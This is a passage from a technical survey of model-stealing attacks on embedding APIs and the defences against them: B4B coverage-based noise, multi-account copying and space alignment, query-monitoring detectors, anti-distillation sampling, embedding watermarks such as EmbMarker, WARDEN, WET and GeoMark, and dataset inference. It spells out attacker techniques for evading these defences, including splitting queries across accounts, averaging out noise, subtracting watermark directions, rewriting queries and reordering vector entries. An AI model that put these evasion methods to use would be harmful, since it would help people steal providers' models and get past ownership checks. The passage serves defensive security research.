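| Copy from 50,000 queries, no defence | 65.2% | 63.1% |
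| Copy from 50,000 queries, B4B | 35.72% | 19.74% |
| Copy from 100,000 queries, no defence | 68.1% | 61.5% |
| Copy from 100,000 queries, B4B | 12.01% | 19.96% |
| Copy from two accounts, 50,000 queries each, B4B | 39.56% | 23.41% |
| Copy from six accounts, 16,700 queries each, B4B | 26.62% | 24.32% |

No constant noise level in the earlier tests separated honest users from thieves nearly as well. But the 12.01% is for a thief who keeps training on worthless answers. The noise depends on coverage at the time of each query, so an account's first answers have almost no noise. The thief who stopped at 50,000 queries got a much better copy, and one who discarded the noisiest answers might do better still, though Dubiński and colleagues don't report trying this.

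The copy's accuracy also depends on which pictures the thief sends. With 100,000 pictures from LAION, a huge collection gathered from the web, the copy reached 40.96% on CIFAR-10 under B4B, compared with 64.92% without the defence. LAION pictures also fill a large share of the buckets, so coverage alone doesn't explain why this copy did so much better than the one made with ImageNet. On the easy clothing task, even the copy made with 100,000 ImageNet queries scored 69.63%.

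Repeated queries are another possible weakness of B4B. Sending the same picture again adds to the thief's bill but doesn't increase the measured coverage, because the picture falls in a bucket that has already been counted. Unless the provider fixes the noise for each input, the thief could average it out over repeated queries, but no experiment has tested B4B against this.

No published attack seems to target B4B directly. The closest is BESA, by Ren and colleagues, which restores perturbed vectors. They discuss B4B as related work but test BESA against noise at a fixed level, truncation and rounding. Against B4B, BESA would have to handle a noise level that changes during the attack and an unseen transformation.

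### Customers who need the whole space

All the honest users in these tests had one narrow task. A general search engine embeds documents on every subject, so its coverage might look just like a thief's. If its texts filled the buckets as fast as ImageNet pictures did, the noise would reach σ = 1 after about 100,000 documents. Documents embedded late would then have much noisier vectors than those embedded early, and later queries would be noisy too. Nobody has measured this on a text encoder, but search is a main use of embedding APIs, so this is probably the most serious objection to B4B.

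When Dubiński and colleagues made the setting stricter by lowering β to 30%, close to the coverage of their honest users, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.41% to 88.1%. Reducing α to 0.1 brought it back to 90.17%, but such tuning helps only if the provider knows the coverage of its honest customers.

*ADAGE* (Xu, Boenisch and Dziedzic, 2025) uses the same cost formula for models of graphs, which are networks of linked items, but counts communities, or densely connected groups of items, instead of buckets. On a network of research papers, ADAGE cut the accuracy of a copy trained on embeddings from 87.26% to 31.96%, while users who stayed within one community lost at most 3 points. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some honest users query many communities but call them a rare exception. That may be true for a fraud detector working on one part of a payment network, but it is much less plausible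 for a company that sells embeddings to search engines.

The transformations cause a separate problem for search. A classifier can learn to undo an affine transformation, but a search engine compares vectors directly. Suppose a query has the vector (0.6, 0.8) and two documents have (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their cosine similarities to the query are 0.6 and 0.8, so the second document ranks first. If an account's transformation halves the second number in every vector, the similarities become 0.83 and 0.55, and the ranking reverses. Rotations and shuffles preserve the angles between vectors and therefore the ranking, so a provider of search embeddings would have to use only those. Dubiński and colleagues tested only classifiers.

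### Aligning the accounts

To combine answers from two accounts, the thief has to translate one account's vectors into the other's space. In the two-account test, both accounts sent the same 10,000 pictures, and the thief fitted a linear model to the resulting pairs of vectors. Every extra account has to use 10,000 queries on these shared pictures, so a thief with six accounts of 16,700 queries each gets only 6,700 new pictures from each account after the first. With ten accounts of 10,000 queries each, the accounts after the first have no queries left for new pictures. Dubiński and colleagues conclude that adding accounts makes the attack impractical.

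That conclusion depends on the figure of 10,000 shared queries. The encoder returns a vector of 2,048 numbers, and without noise, 2,049 suitable pairs of vectors are enough to determine an affine transformation exactly. The answers to each account's first queries are nearly noiseless, so a careful thief might need far fewer shared queries. A thief might not need any, because one student could have a separate last layer for each account and share all its other layers. Neither idea has been tested against B4B. The paper also reports no results for accounts that each keep to one subject, which would keep every account's coverage low.

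One of B4B's transformations, which turns each vector into a string of zeros and ones, is harder to undo. Even 10,000 shared queries didn't align two accounts well. But the transformation also lowered honest users' accuracy more, from 75.47% to 68.42% on house numbers.

Embedding spaces can be aligned even without shared inputs. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a translator called vec2vec on two collections of vectors that came from different encoders and different texts. The translator is trained to produce vectors indistinguishable from real ones in the other space, to return a vector to its starting point when it is translated there and back, and to preserve the similarities between vectors.

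Jha and colleagues tested their method by translating each vector and checking whether the nearest of 8,192 candidates belonged to the same text. It did 99% of the time when they translated from the Granite encoder to the GTR encoder, and the translated vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 to the true ones. The match rate was 82% for the weakest pair of encoders. Match rates were much lower on medical records, which were unlike the training texts, and one pair reached only 1%. Training was unstable, so the researchers ran it several times and kept the best result.

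The vec2vec paper considers a leaked database rather than a thief with several accounts. Two accounts at the same API should be easier to align than two different encoders, because the accounts' embeddings differ only by an affine transformation. But vec2vec used a million vectors from each side in its main tests, 20 times as many as either account collected in the two-account attack on B4B. According to its title, a follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), uses linear transformations for alignment, which is close to what undoing B4B would take. Nobody seems to have tried either method on embeddings from accounts with different B4B transformations.

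Separate spaces may still protect databases that a stolen text encoder could otherwise search, although B4B wasn't designed for this. If every customer's vectors were in a different space, a copy made through the thief's account couldn't search another customer's database until the thief had aligned the two spaces. The thief would have the leaked vectors but probably not a list of matching texts, and vec2vec was built for this situation. This use of the transformations is also untested.

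### Would a generator stand out?

A generator trained to make the two students disagree might fill B4B's buckets quickly, because the training keeps pushing it towards new kinds of image. Beetham and colleagues used up to 20 million queries, 200 times the 100,000 ImageNet pictures needed to fill 80% of the buckets.

B4B counts buckets in the target's embedding space, and images that the students represent differently may land close together there. An encoder trained on photographs might give nearly the same vector to many kinds of meaningless texture, so the generator could send millions of queries with little penalty. Those answers would probably teach the students little about photographs, so low coverage could also indicate a poor attack. The thief could also use the students' embeddings to estimate which buckets a query would fill, and avoid new ones. These possibilities are conjecture,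 because no published experiment has tested dual students, DisGUIDE or the data-free encoder attack DaES against B4B.

Generated images are easier to recognise by their content. *FlowGuard* (Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to estimate how likely an image is among a classifier's normal inputs, and blocked unlikely ones. The filter caught all 200 test queries from DisGUIDE and 96.5% of those from MAZE, but it also blocked 17% of legitimate queries. It protected a CIFAR-10 classifier and, like the filter in *MisGUIDE*, would be poorly suited to a general embedding API.

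### Watching how users query

PRADA, an older detector, measures the distances between one account's queries and tests whether they follow a bell curve, as distances between honest queries are expected to. In tests by Schwarzer and colleagues, PRADA detected 83% of DisGUIDE's queries when they came from one account and none when they came from 100 accounts. The second result was almost inevitable, because splitting 200 queries across 100 accounts leaves two per account, too few to test any distribution. It still shows that PRADA depends entirely on queries from the same attacker being grouped together.

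PRADA also suits encoders badly because attacks on them usually use ordinary pictures or text. Dziedzic and colleagues point out that detectors like PRADA don't recognise attacks that use only natural data. PRADA might still catch a generator attack on an image encoder if the attack is run from a single account.

A provider can also make users do extra computation. In a proof-of-work scheme, the API sends a puzzle with each answer. The user must find a suffix for a given string so that the hash of the combined string starts with enough zeros. Checking a solution is quick, but finding one takes many guesses, and each extra binary zero doubles the expected work. The version Dziedzic and colleagues discuss gives harder puzzles to users whose queries reveal more than a typical user's would. For classifiers, the provider can estimate this from the class probabilities. Encoders don't output class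 probabilities, and they have so many possible downstream uses that there is no typical user to compare against.

B4B's coverage could serve as the missing measure. Dubiński and colleagues list puzzles, higher fees and waiting times as alternatives to noise, though they test only noise. Any of these alternatives would suit a search company better because its vectors would stay accurate, but the company would still face the same penalty as a thief with equal coverage. If unlocking each vector took one second of computing, the 8.7 million texts that Tamber and colleagues used would require about 2,400 hours of processor time, whether the customer was building a search engine or copying the model.

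Thesia and Suthar designed their trajectory detector to catch their own attack, DiMEx. The first of its two parts compares the target's label with the labels from several smaller models and flags queries on which they disagree. The second tracks a user's queries through the target's internal features. For three consecutive queries with feature vectors h₁, h₂ and h₃, it computes the cosine similarity between the steps h₂ − h₁ and h₃ − h₂. A search that keeps moving in one direction should score above zero.

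On a CIFAR-10 classifier, the label comparison alone cut the attack's success rate from 84.9% to 55.4%, and the trajectory check alone cut it to 41.2%. Using both cut it to 21.6%. Honest users lost 1.4 points of accuracy.

Independent honest queries should score about −0.5 on the trajectory check, not about zero as Thesia and Suthar say in explaining it, because h₂ appears in both steps with opposite signs. If one step happens to lead to an unusual vector, the next usually leads back. DiMEx sends clusters of random variations around a chosen point, and consecutive queries within a cluster should also score about −0.5, so it is unclear why the check works as well as reported.

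The label comparison doesn't work for encoders, because they don't output labels. The trajectory check needs only vectors, which encoders do produce. But a thief who sends a fixed collection of web passages isn't searching for anything and can send them in any order. A dual student attack draws each batch from fresh noise, so any drift would appear slowly across batches rather than from one query to the next. At best, the check would catch attacks that choose each query based on previous answers, and only within a single account.

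### Copying through thousands of accounts

Large campaigns already use many accounts. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) cites Anthropic's reports of copying through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and of another operation that passed on almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, an average of only about six requests per account per day. These campaigns targeted chat models, not encoders.

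Khilar asked whether a provider could spot a group of coordinated accounts from their queries alone. The detector embeds every query, summarises each account's topics, and looks for accounts whose topics deviate from normal traffic in the same direction. Honest users' topics can also shift together, for instance when students share a homework deadline or a company runs one script from several accounts. The detector can therefore identify a campaign only if it stands out more than the most coordinated honest group that week.

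In tests on 17 weeks of real chat traffic, the best detector caught 50 accounts sending questions from a mathematics dataset every week, with false alarms in about 2% of weeks. Mixing in an equal number of ordinary prompts lowered detection to between 50% and 96%, depending on the set-up. However, in the experiments with injected campaigns, the thief's accounts made up 14% to 50% of all accounts. Khilar found no usable detector at shares of 2.5% or less, and 50 accounts among 100,000 would be 0.05%. The detector also flagged honest benchmarking as copying. Partial links from payment or network data would help a great deal. In one test, 30% of a campaign's accounts were enough to find nearly all the rest, though that test assumed the provider knew the size of the campaign.

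In these tests, campaigns that escaped every detector improved a small student's mathematics at most 42% as much as an obvious campaign did, because the student learned almost nothing about mathematics from ordinary prompts. That finding probably doesn't carry over to general text encoders. Tamber and colleagues copied two of them with ordinary web passages and search queries, so the inconspicuous queries were also the useful ones. Honest embedding customers may also be more coordinated than chat users, since many send whole document collections by script. Nobody has run Khilar's detector on an embedding API's traffic.

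*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a system that makes extra accounts less useful without having to find them. A generative model draws random numbers for each answer, and the system chooses the seed for those numbers from the meaning of the request and the number of similar requests the account has already made. A single user still gets varied answers with the usual probabilities. But if 50 accounts each ask for a picture of a fox for the first time, they all get the same seed and therefore nearly the same picture.

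In the simplest version, K accounts that each make T requests together collect only T different answers. The bound on the gap between a student's performance on its training data and on new data then shrinks in proportion to 1/√T instead of 1/√(KT). With 50 accounts, the bound is about seven times as large. Diao and colleagues report that students copied from image and language models did worse under this scheme.

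Coordinating random choices across accounts can't protect an embedding API without changes, because an encoder normally returns the same vector for the same text every time. If 50 accounts send 50 different texts, they get 50 useful answers. Coordination could apply to the noise that a defence like B4B adds. If the API fixed the noise for each input, used the same noise for all accounts and added it before each account's transformation, a thief couldn't average it away by sending one text through many accounts. The thief could still send different texts from each account, however, and no experiment has tested the combination.

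## Watermarks in embeddings

A thief who sends ordinary text through enough accounts can get past most limits on collecting vectors. A watermark may let the provider recognise the copy later, though it doesn't prevent the theft. *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (Shetty, 2025) describes how this works. The provider changes some or all of the vectors it returns, following a secret rule. The thief trains a student on these vectors, and the student learns the rule too. Once the thief sells access to the copy, the provider queries it as an ordinary customer and checks whether its vectors follow the rule.

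A useful watermark must leave the vectors usable for customers and stay detectable after a copy is trained on them, even if someone tries to remove it. The test for the watermark must also rarely flag a model that isn't a copy. These requirements conflict, since a larger change to the vectors is easier to detect in a copy but makes the vectors less useful to customers.

The provider also needs access to the copy's outputs to test for a watermark. Krishna and colleagues point out that a watermark is irrelevant if the thief keeps the copy private. The problem is wider with embeddings, because the tests below all need the copy's vectors. A thief who runs a search engine on the copy and shows users only the search results would never reveal those vectors.

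### Trigger words and a secret vector

Peng, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Copying My Model?*, proposed EmbMarker, which they describe as the first copyright protection for embedding APIs. The provider chooses 20 trigger words and a secret vector w, which papers usually call the target embedding. For a text with true vector e, it counts the different trigger words in the text, up to four, and mixes in the secret vector accordingly:

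q = min(number of trigger words, 4) / 4

returned vector = (1 − q)·e + q·w, rescaled to length 1

Suppose the true vector e is (0.6, 0.8) and the secret vector w is (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to it. With one trigger word, q is 0.25 and the mixture is (0.65, 0.45), or (0.82, 0.57) after rescaling. Its cosine similarity to e is 0.95, and its similarity to w rises from 0 to 0.32. Two trigger words would raise the similarity to w to 0.71, and four would replace e completely, but few texts contain so many.

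To test a suspect service, the provider sends it some texts made of four trigger words and others made of four ordinary words, then measures how similar each returned vector is to w. For example, the trigger texts might score 0.31, 0.35, 0.38 and 0.40, and the ordinary ones 0.22, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.33. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the cut-off that best separates the two groups. Here, three of the four ordinary scores and none of the trigger scores fall below 0.30, a gap of 0.75. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the trigger words made no difference. It is about 0.23 in this example, which is weak evidence because each group has only four texts. With 20 texts per group and no overlap, it would be about 1 in 69 billion. A tiny p-value therefore means that the groups hardly overlap, but the difference between their scores may still be small.

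Peng and colleagues marked vectors from an older OpenAI embedding model and trained BERT students on them. On four collections of texts, average similarity to w was 4 to 13 percentage points higher for trigger texts than for ordinary texts, with p-values below 0.00001. Classifiers that customers might build on the marked vectors lost at most about 0.2 points of accuracy.

Trigger words that are too common spoil many vectors and make the mark easy to notice, but if they are too rare, the copy may never learn the mark. Peng and colleagues tried an older scheme with a single rare trigger, and the copies did not reliably inherit the mark, probably because the thief's texts rarely if ever contained that word. With EmbMarker, the copies learned the effect of each trigger word separately, so they reacted to four together even when no text in the thief's collection contained four.

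Classification accuracy may understate the harm to search customers. If two unrelated texts each contain two trigger words, and their original vectors are at right angles to each other and to w, the mixing formula raises their similarity from 0 to 0.5. A search could then return a document just because it and the query both contain trigger words, even different ones. Such texts are uncommon, and Peng and colleagues didn't measure search quality.

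### Removing the shared direction

EmbMarker pulls every marked vector towards the same point, so a thief can look for that shared shift. *WARDEN* (Shetty, Teng and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that compares the provider's vectors with those of a public model that has no watermark. The attack treats pairs of texts as suspicious if the provider's vectors make them unusually similar. It then finds the directions the suspicious vectors share and subtracts them from the collected vectors before training the copy.

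On AG News, a collection of news articles, this cut the gap between trigger texts and ordinary texts from 12.8 points to 0.3. On SST2, a collection of film reviews, it cut the gap from 3.6 points to 1.0 and lowered the copy's classification accuracy from 93.1% to 90.5%. The researchers could rebuild the secret vector from the directions that the attack removed, with a cosine similarity above 0.99.

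Their answer, also called WARDEN, uses several secret vectors, each with its own trigger words. The provider needs only one to show up in the copy, so the thief has to find them all. But each additional vector adds another chance of accusing an innocent model. With ten independent tests and a threshold of 0.05, an innocent model would fail at least one about 40% of the time. At the stricter threshold of 0.005 that Peng and colleagues used, the figure would still be about 5%. Shetty and colleagues saw misleading p-values on unmarked models when they used many vectors, and they advise providers to look at the size of the gap as well. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests would be a simple correction.

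Removing enough shared directions can defeat WARDEN too. In *Robust and Minimally Invasive Watermarking for EaaS*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) removed 50 from the film-review vectors, and WARDEN's p-value rose above 0.08.

### Rewriting the queries

A thief can also weaken the watermark without finding the trigger words. *WET* (Shetty, Xu and Lau, 2024) used a language model or a translation program to rewrite each text several times, then averaged the vectors of the rewrites. If only one of three rewrites keeps the trigger word, the average contains roughly a third of the watermark. The attack costs more because each text needs several queries (between 2.7 and 4.9 on average when GPT-3.5 did the rewriting).

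The same paper proposes a mark that doesn't depend on words. The provider multiplies every vector by a secret matrix T and rescales the result:

returned vector = T·e, rescaled to length 1

With two numbers per vector, T might replace the first with 0.8 of itself plus 0.2 of the second, and the second with 0.8 of itself plus 0.2 of the first. Then (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0.64, 0.76) before rescaling. In the actual scheme, WET, each returned number is a mix of 25 of the original 1,536. To test a suspect, the provider applies the reverse of T to the suspect's vectors and checks whether the results resemble its own unmarked vectors.

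Averaging doesn't remove this mark, because the average of several transformed vectors is itself a transformed vector. The table compares WET with WARDEN when GPT-3.5 did the rewriting. Each figure is the probability that a marked example scores higher on the test than one from a comparison group, so 50% is no better than chance.

| Texts | WARDEN, original queries | WARDEN, rewritten queries | WET, rewritten queries |
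|---|---|---|---|
| Emails (Enron) | 97.4% | 68.9% | 100% |
| Film reviews (SST2) | 86.8% | 75.9% | 100% |
| News (MIND) | 98.1% | 79.4% | 100% |
| News (AG News) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

AG News is the exception for WARDEN, probably because its texts are several times longer than those in the other datasets, and rewriting a long text can introduce new trigger words. WET's perfect scores come from a fairly easy comparison with vectors made using a different secret matrix, so they are little evidence of how the test would perform on an encoder that someone else had trained honestly.

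WET's test works only if the suspect returns its numbers in the provider's order. In *RegionMarker*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) moved every number in the vectors 100 places along, and the gap in WET's test fell from 90 points to about zero. Reordering all the vectors in the same way doesn't change the similarity between any two of them, so the copy works as well as before. However, it is no longer interchangeable with the original, so a buyer whose database holds the original's vectors would have to reorder those too. A provider could probably undo the reordering by comparing how each number varies across many texts in the suspect's vectors and in its own. This comparison comes close to an ownership test that needs no watermark, but nobody seems to have tried it.

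EmbMarker has the same weakness in its basic form, but Peng and colleagues fixed it by using the embedding of a particular text as the secret vector. The provider asks the suspect service to embed that text. If the thief has shuffled the entries of every vector in the same way, the secret vector comes back with the same shuffle, so the comparison still works.

WET also changes the vectors far more than the other marks do. In Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), *Geometry-Aware Localized Watermarking for Copyright Protection in Embedding-as-a-Service*, the average cosine similarity between original and WET-marked vectors was about zero, compared with about 98% for WARDEN. The comparison is a little unfair, because a rotation could also bring the similarity down to zero without changing any search results. But WET's matrix is not a rotation and may well change rankings. Shetty and colleagues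 tested only classification, and they list retrieval as future work. Introducing WET today would also make a provider's new vectors incompatible with those its customers had already stored.

### A different place in every vector

Wang and colleagues' method, ESpeW, keeps the trigger words but avoids the shared direction that revealed EmbMarker's watermark. When a text contains a trigger word, the provider finds the entries of its vector that are closest to zero and overwrites them with the corresponding entries of the secret vector. For example, it would overwrite the third entry of (0.624, −0.308, 0.047, 0.716). The entries closest to zero are usually in different positions for different texts, so the marked vectors have no single component for the thief to subtract. The provider has to replace at least 15% of the entries for the copy to learn the mark.

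ESpeW's p-value was still below 10⁻¹¹ after 50 directions were removed from the film-review vectors. Wang and colleagues also count it as an advantage that removing more directions ruins the copy, whose accuracy fell to 73.6% when they removed 1,000. However, the same removal lowered the accuracy of a copy with no watermark to 75.9%, so most of the damage was not due to ESpeW.

ESpeW still relies on trigger words, and rewriting can defeat it. When Yang and colleagues tested this on film reviews, the p-value rose above 0.5 whether a translation program or a language model did the rewriting. ESpeW may also change the vectors more than Wang and colleagues report. They give a change in cosine similarity of less than 1%, while Chen and colleagues measured about 3%.

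### Marks that depend on meaning

Rewriting a text should barely change its meaning, and therefore its vector. Yang and colleagues rely on this in RegionMarker. They reduce each vector to a few numbers and divide the resulting space into regions with random planes, much as B4B sorts vectors into buckets. The provider secretly picks some regions as triggers, gives each its own secret vector, and mixes that vector into every embedding that falls in the region.

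On film reviews, RegionMarker's watermark was still detectable after clustering-based removal, rewriting, reordering and shortening of the vectors, though the p-value after clustering-based removal was just under the threshold of 0.05. WARDEN, ESpeW and WET each failed at least one of these tests.

False accusations are a bigger problem. Chen and colleagues found no official code for RegionMarker, so they rebuilt it from its description and applied its test to copies trained on unmarked vectors. The test wrongly flagged the copies on three of four text collections, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁰ on both news collections. Texts from one region can lie closer than other texts to a secret vector because of their subject. If a trigger region contains sports news and its secret vector comes from an article about football, any decent encoder will place them close together. Unless the provider corrects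 for this, a positive result doesn't prove copying. However, the rebuilt version may differ from the original in ways that affect these results.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Essence to Defense*, also mark chosen regions but object to adding the same fixed vector to every embedding in them. Their method, SemMark, uses a small neural network to compute a different mark for each embedding, with similar embeddings getting similar marks. The provider adds more of the mark to unusual embeddings, where a change should be harder to notice. SemMark also uses normal texts for its test. EmbMarker's test uses four trigger words in a row, which would be odd for a customer to send, so a thief might recognise it and return false answers. Li and colleagues report that the mark stayed detectable in several attack scenarios on the same four collections. Judging from the paper's description of the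 test, reordering the numbers in the suspect's vectors should defeat SemMark, as it does WET, because the test compares those vectors directly with marks computed in the provider's own space.

Chen and colleagues designed GeoMark to avoid RegionMarker's false accusations. It has one secret vector w, which is the embedding of a real text. The provider selects five other embeddings as anchors, each as far as possible from w and from the anchors already chosen. The mark applies only near an anchor, in neighbourhoods that each cover 4% of the texts:

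returned vector = e + 0.4·w, rescaled to length 1

An unmarked model should place texts near the anchors far from w. If a suspect model places those texts closer to w than it places other texts, their subject matter is unlikely to be the reason.

Chen and colleagues then compared four marks under the same attacks. The table shows in how many of the four text collections the provider could still detect each mark at the 0.05 threshold.

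| Attack | WARDEN | ESpeW | WET | GeoMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering-based removal | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Rewriting by translation | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Rewriting by a language model | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Reordering the numbers | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Keeping only the first 1,024 numbers | 4 | 4 | test not possible | 4 |

The older watermarks look better in this table than in the papers that proposed replacements for them. Yang and colleagues found that rewriting by translation defeated WARDEN on film reviews, with a p-value above 0.30, while Chen and colleagues still detected the watermark, with a p-value below 0.0001. This may be because the two groups prepared their rewrites differently. The table also tests attacks one at a time, whereas a thief can try several and combine them.

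### How often would the test accuse an innocent model?

GeoMark did not flag any unmarked copy, and the p-values for these copies were above 0.38 on all four collections. But Chen and colleagues ran each experiment only three times, for a total of 12 unmarked copies. Even if none of the 12 was flagged, the true rate of false accusations could be as high as about 22% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval).

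These unmarked copies are also odd stand-ins for innocent models, because they are stolen copies themselves. Peng and colleagues, like Chen and colleagues, made them by training a student on the provider's vectors without the watermark. A competitor's independently trained encoder would arrange its vectors differently, and a court would care much more about that kind of model.

Detection also depends on the p-value threshold. Peng and colleagues required a p-value below 0.005, but the later papers on RegionMarker and GeoMark accept 0.05. On two of the four collections, Peng and colleagues reported only that the p-value for an unmarked copy was above 0.03, so a threshold of 0.05 might wrongly flag that copy as watermarked, while 0.005 would not.

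### A thief who has seen unmarked vectors

All of these attacks assume that the thief sees only marked vectors. *HaloMark* (Sharma, 2026) considers an attacker who has both marked and clean vectors for the same inputs and trains a network to turn marked vectors into clean ones. After training on 100,000 pairs, detection of a rebuilt version of ESpeW's mark fell from about 71% to 55%, where 50% is chance. Detection of a rebuilt approximation of WET fell to 50% under a related attack, which assumes the attacker knows the direction of the mark.

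An API doesn't normally return both the marked and unmarked versions of a vector, but a thief might still get both. Anyone who stored embeddings before the provider introduced the watermark could send the same texts again and get the marked versions. Tamber and colleagues noted that Cohere has even published large sets of its embeddings. If the watermark relies on trigger words, a thief might be able to make nearly matching pairs by deleting one word at a time from a text. Nobody has tested these methods.

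Sharma's own watermark, HaloMark, withstood this attacker on some encoders but not others. It failed on encoders whose vectors vary mainly along a small share of their dimensions, as did every other design in the comparison, sometimes after the attacker had seen only ten pairs. A watermark has to be small, but even a small change stands out on these encoders because their natural vectors hardly vary in most directions. Sharma found the cut-off between the two groups of encoders by experiment and has no explanation for its exact value. HaloMark is meant to establish where a single vector came from, using a signed record that accompanies it. Sharma did not test whether a student trained on marked vectors inherits the mark.

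### Marking an image encoder

Dziedzic and colleagues build the watermark into an image encoder during training instead of adding it to the outputs. Contrastive training teaches an encoder to ignore changes to an image, but they also trained theirs to keep information about one additional change, rotation. They trained a small network to predict from the vector whether an image had been rotated by less or more than 180 degrees. The provider keeps this network and applies it to vectors from a suspect's encoder. If that encoder was trained independently, the predictions should be right about half the time.

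A copy made with 50,000 queries to a CIFAR-10 encoder did significantly better than that, with a p-value of about 10⁻²¹. With 10,000 queries, the p-value was about 10⁻¹³. The watermark also passed to copies trained with different losses.

The method assumes that honest encoders don't happen to contain the same information, and that the thief can't guess the secret change and train the copy to ignore it. Dziedzic and colleagues call these assumptions heavy. Rotation is a poor choice under the first assumption, because the same paper mentions predicting an image's rotation as a common way to train encoders, and an honest encoder trained that way might fail the test. A provider would need a more unusual change, and would also have to retrain its encoder. Reordering the numbers would probably break this test as well, because the extra network depends on their order, though the paper doesn't try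 it.

SSLGuard, by Cong, He and Zhang (2022), fine-tunes a trained encoder to carry a watermark. During fine-tuning, it also trains a stand-in copy of the encoder so that the watermark survives copying. MEA-Defender (2024) tests its watermark on classifiers and also on stolen self-supervised encoders.

### What invented queries would pick up

All the text experiments above train the copy on real texts, usually from the same collections used to evaluate it. Chen and colleagues cite the dual student method as a model-stealing attack but don't test GeoMark against it. No published experiment seems to have tested an embedding watermark on a copy trained with invented queries, so most of what follows is inference.

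A copy can learn a watermark only from answers that contain it. In EmbMarker, WARDEN and ESpeW, whether an answer contains the watermark depends on the words in the query. If a thief wrote 20-word queries by drawing evenly from a vocabulary of 50,000 words, fewer than 1% of them would contain any of 20 trigger words. The share would rise again if the thief drew words as often as they occur in normal text. If the thief used a language model to write queries only about heart disease, they might never include a trigger word from business news. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the best trigger words depend on the thief's texts and suggest choosing among several sets according to what an account has already asked, which would help only if the account kept to the same subject.

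RegionMarker, SemMark and GeoMark depend on where queries land in the embedding space. GeoMark's neighbourhoods cover up to 20% of real texts, but nonsense queries could fall almost entirely outside them, or almost entirely inside one. A generator trained to find disagreement between two students might reach them more often than random text does. The mark switches on abruptly at the edge of a neighbourhood, which is hard for a student to learn. Two students may well disagree there, and the generator would then steer more queries towards the mark. As with false outputs, the second student does not protect the thief from the watermark.

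WET avoids the problem because it transforms every vector, whatever the input, so any copy that reproduces the provider's vectors well also reproduces the transformation. The test still requires the copy to be accurate on the provider's test texts, and a copy trained on nonsense may not be. The rotation mark of Dziedzic and colleagues is also built into the whole encoder, but it may transfer less well through generated images. Some of these may be abstract textures with no right way up, and their vectors might contain little information about rotation.

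The closest experiment concerns image classifiers. Xu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Honeytrace*, propose a watermark that can pass to a copy even if the thief never sends a trigger image. For each query, the provider measures its similarity s to the secret trigger images, on a scale from 0 to 1, and moves the answer towards a chosen class:

returned logits = (1 − s^α)·true logits + s^α·logits of the chosen class

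With α = 2, a query with a similarity of 0.5 gets an answer that is a quarter of the way to the chosen class. The copy learns that the chosen class becomes more likely as an image gets closer to the triggers, and it extends this pattern to the triggers themselves. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, the mark succeeded 65.0% of the time against one simple attack and 53.6% against another. Both attackers started from real images in a different dataset, so neither result covers entirely synthetic queries.

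A gradual mark might still work better on invented queries than one that is either on or off. An embedding provider could make the mark weaken slowly with distance from each anchor, so that queries well outside the neighbourhood would still carry a trace of it. This would slightly alter many more customers' vectors, and a wider mark would also make it harder to find unmarked texts for the comparison.

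## Proving theft and acting on it

A provider can test for a watermark only if it added one before the theft. Two other tests need no change to the vectors that customers receive. Dataset inference looks for traces of the owner's training data in the suspect model, and fingerprinting checks whether that model arranges inputs in the same pattern as the owner's.

### Traces of the training data

A model usually responds to its training examples slightly differently from similar examples it has never seen. A student that imitates the model closely should show some of this difference, even if the thief never had the training data. A model that someone else trained on other data should respond to both groups alike.

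Dataset inference began as a test for classifiers, where training examples tend to lie further than unseen ones from the boundaries between classes. Encoders have no such boundaries, so Dziedzic and colleagues first compared loss values, expecting the contrastive loss to be lower for training pictures than for unseen ones. But on encoders trained without labels, the test found no significant difference, with p-values from 0.79 to 1.0. The researchers suggest that encoders memorise their training pictures less than classifiers do, because the training alters the pictures more heavily. Even on ImageNet classifiers the test was erratic, with p-values as low as 0.00001 for 64 pictures but above 0.8 for 256.

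A loss value also reduces each picture's vector to a single number. Dziedzic, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models*, got a clearer signal with a four-step test that uses the whole vector.

1. The tester splits the owner's training pictures into two parts and gets the suspect encoder's vectors for the first part.
2. The tester fits a density model to those vectors. It is a sum of bell-shaped clouds, and its value is high where many vectors lie.
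3. The tester computes the average log-density of the suspect's vectors for the second part of the training pictures, and for unseen pictures from the same source.
4. A t-test asks whether the average is higher for the training pictures. A p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence of theft, and anything else is inconclusive.

The density model has the form

p(h) = Σₖ πₖ N(h; μₖ, Σₖ)

where h is a vector, and cloud k has centre μₖ, spread Σₖ and share πₖ of the total. Dziedzic and colleagues used 10 clouds for the smaller datasets and 50 for ImageNet.

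The difference for any one picture is tiny, so the test needs many pictures. Suppose each vector has one number and the density model is a single bell curve with a spread of 1. If the average squared distance from the centre is 1.0 for training pictures and 1.1 for unseen ones, the average log-densities differ by only 0.05. With 100 pictures in each group, chance alone would produce a gap that large about a third of the time. With 10,000 in each group, it would do so about one time in a million.

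The table gives the p-values for copies made with different query pictures and for encoders trained independently.

| Encoder under test | CIFAR-10 target | SVHN target | ImageNet target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, CIFAR-10 queries | 0.0000009 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| Copy, SVHN queries | 0.040 | below 10⁻⁴⁰ | 0.0003 |
| Copy, STL10 queries | 0.010 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| Copy, ImageNet queries | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.00003 |
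| Independent, trained on CIFAR-100 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.075 |
| Independent, trained on SVHN or CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The test gets all 18 cases right, but some scores are close to the 0.05 threshold. One stolen copy scored 0.040, and one encoder that wasn't stolen scored 0.075. For each target, the signal was strongest when the thief had queried it with the target's own training pictures.

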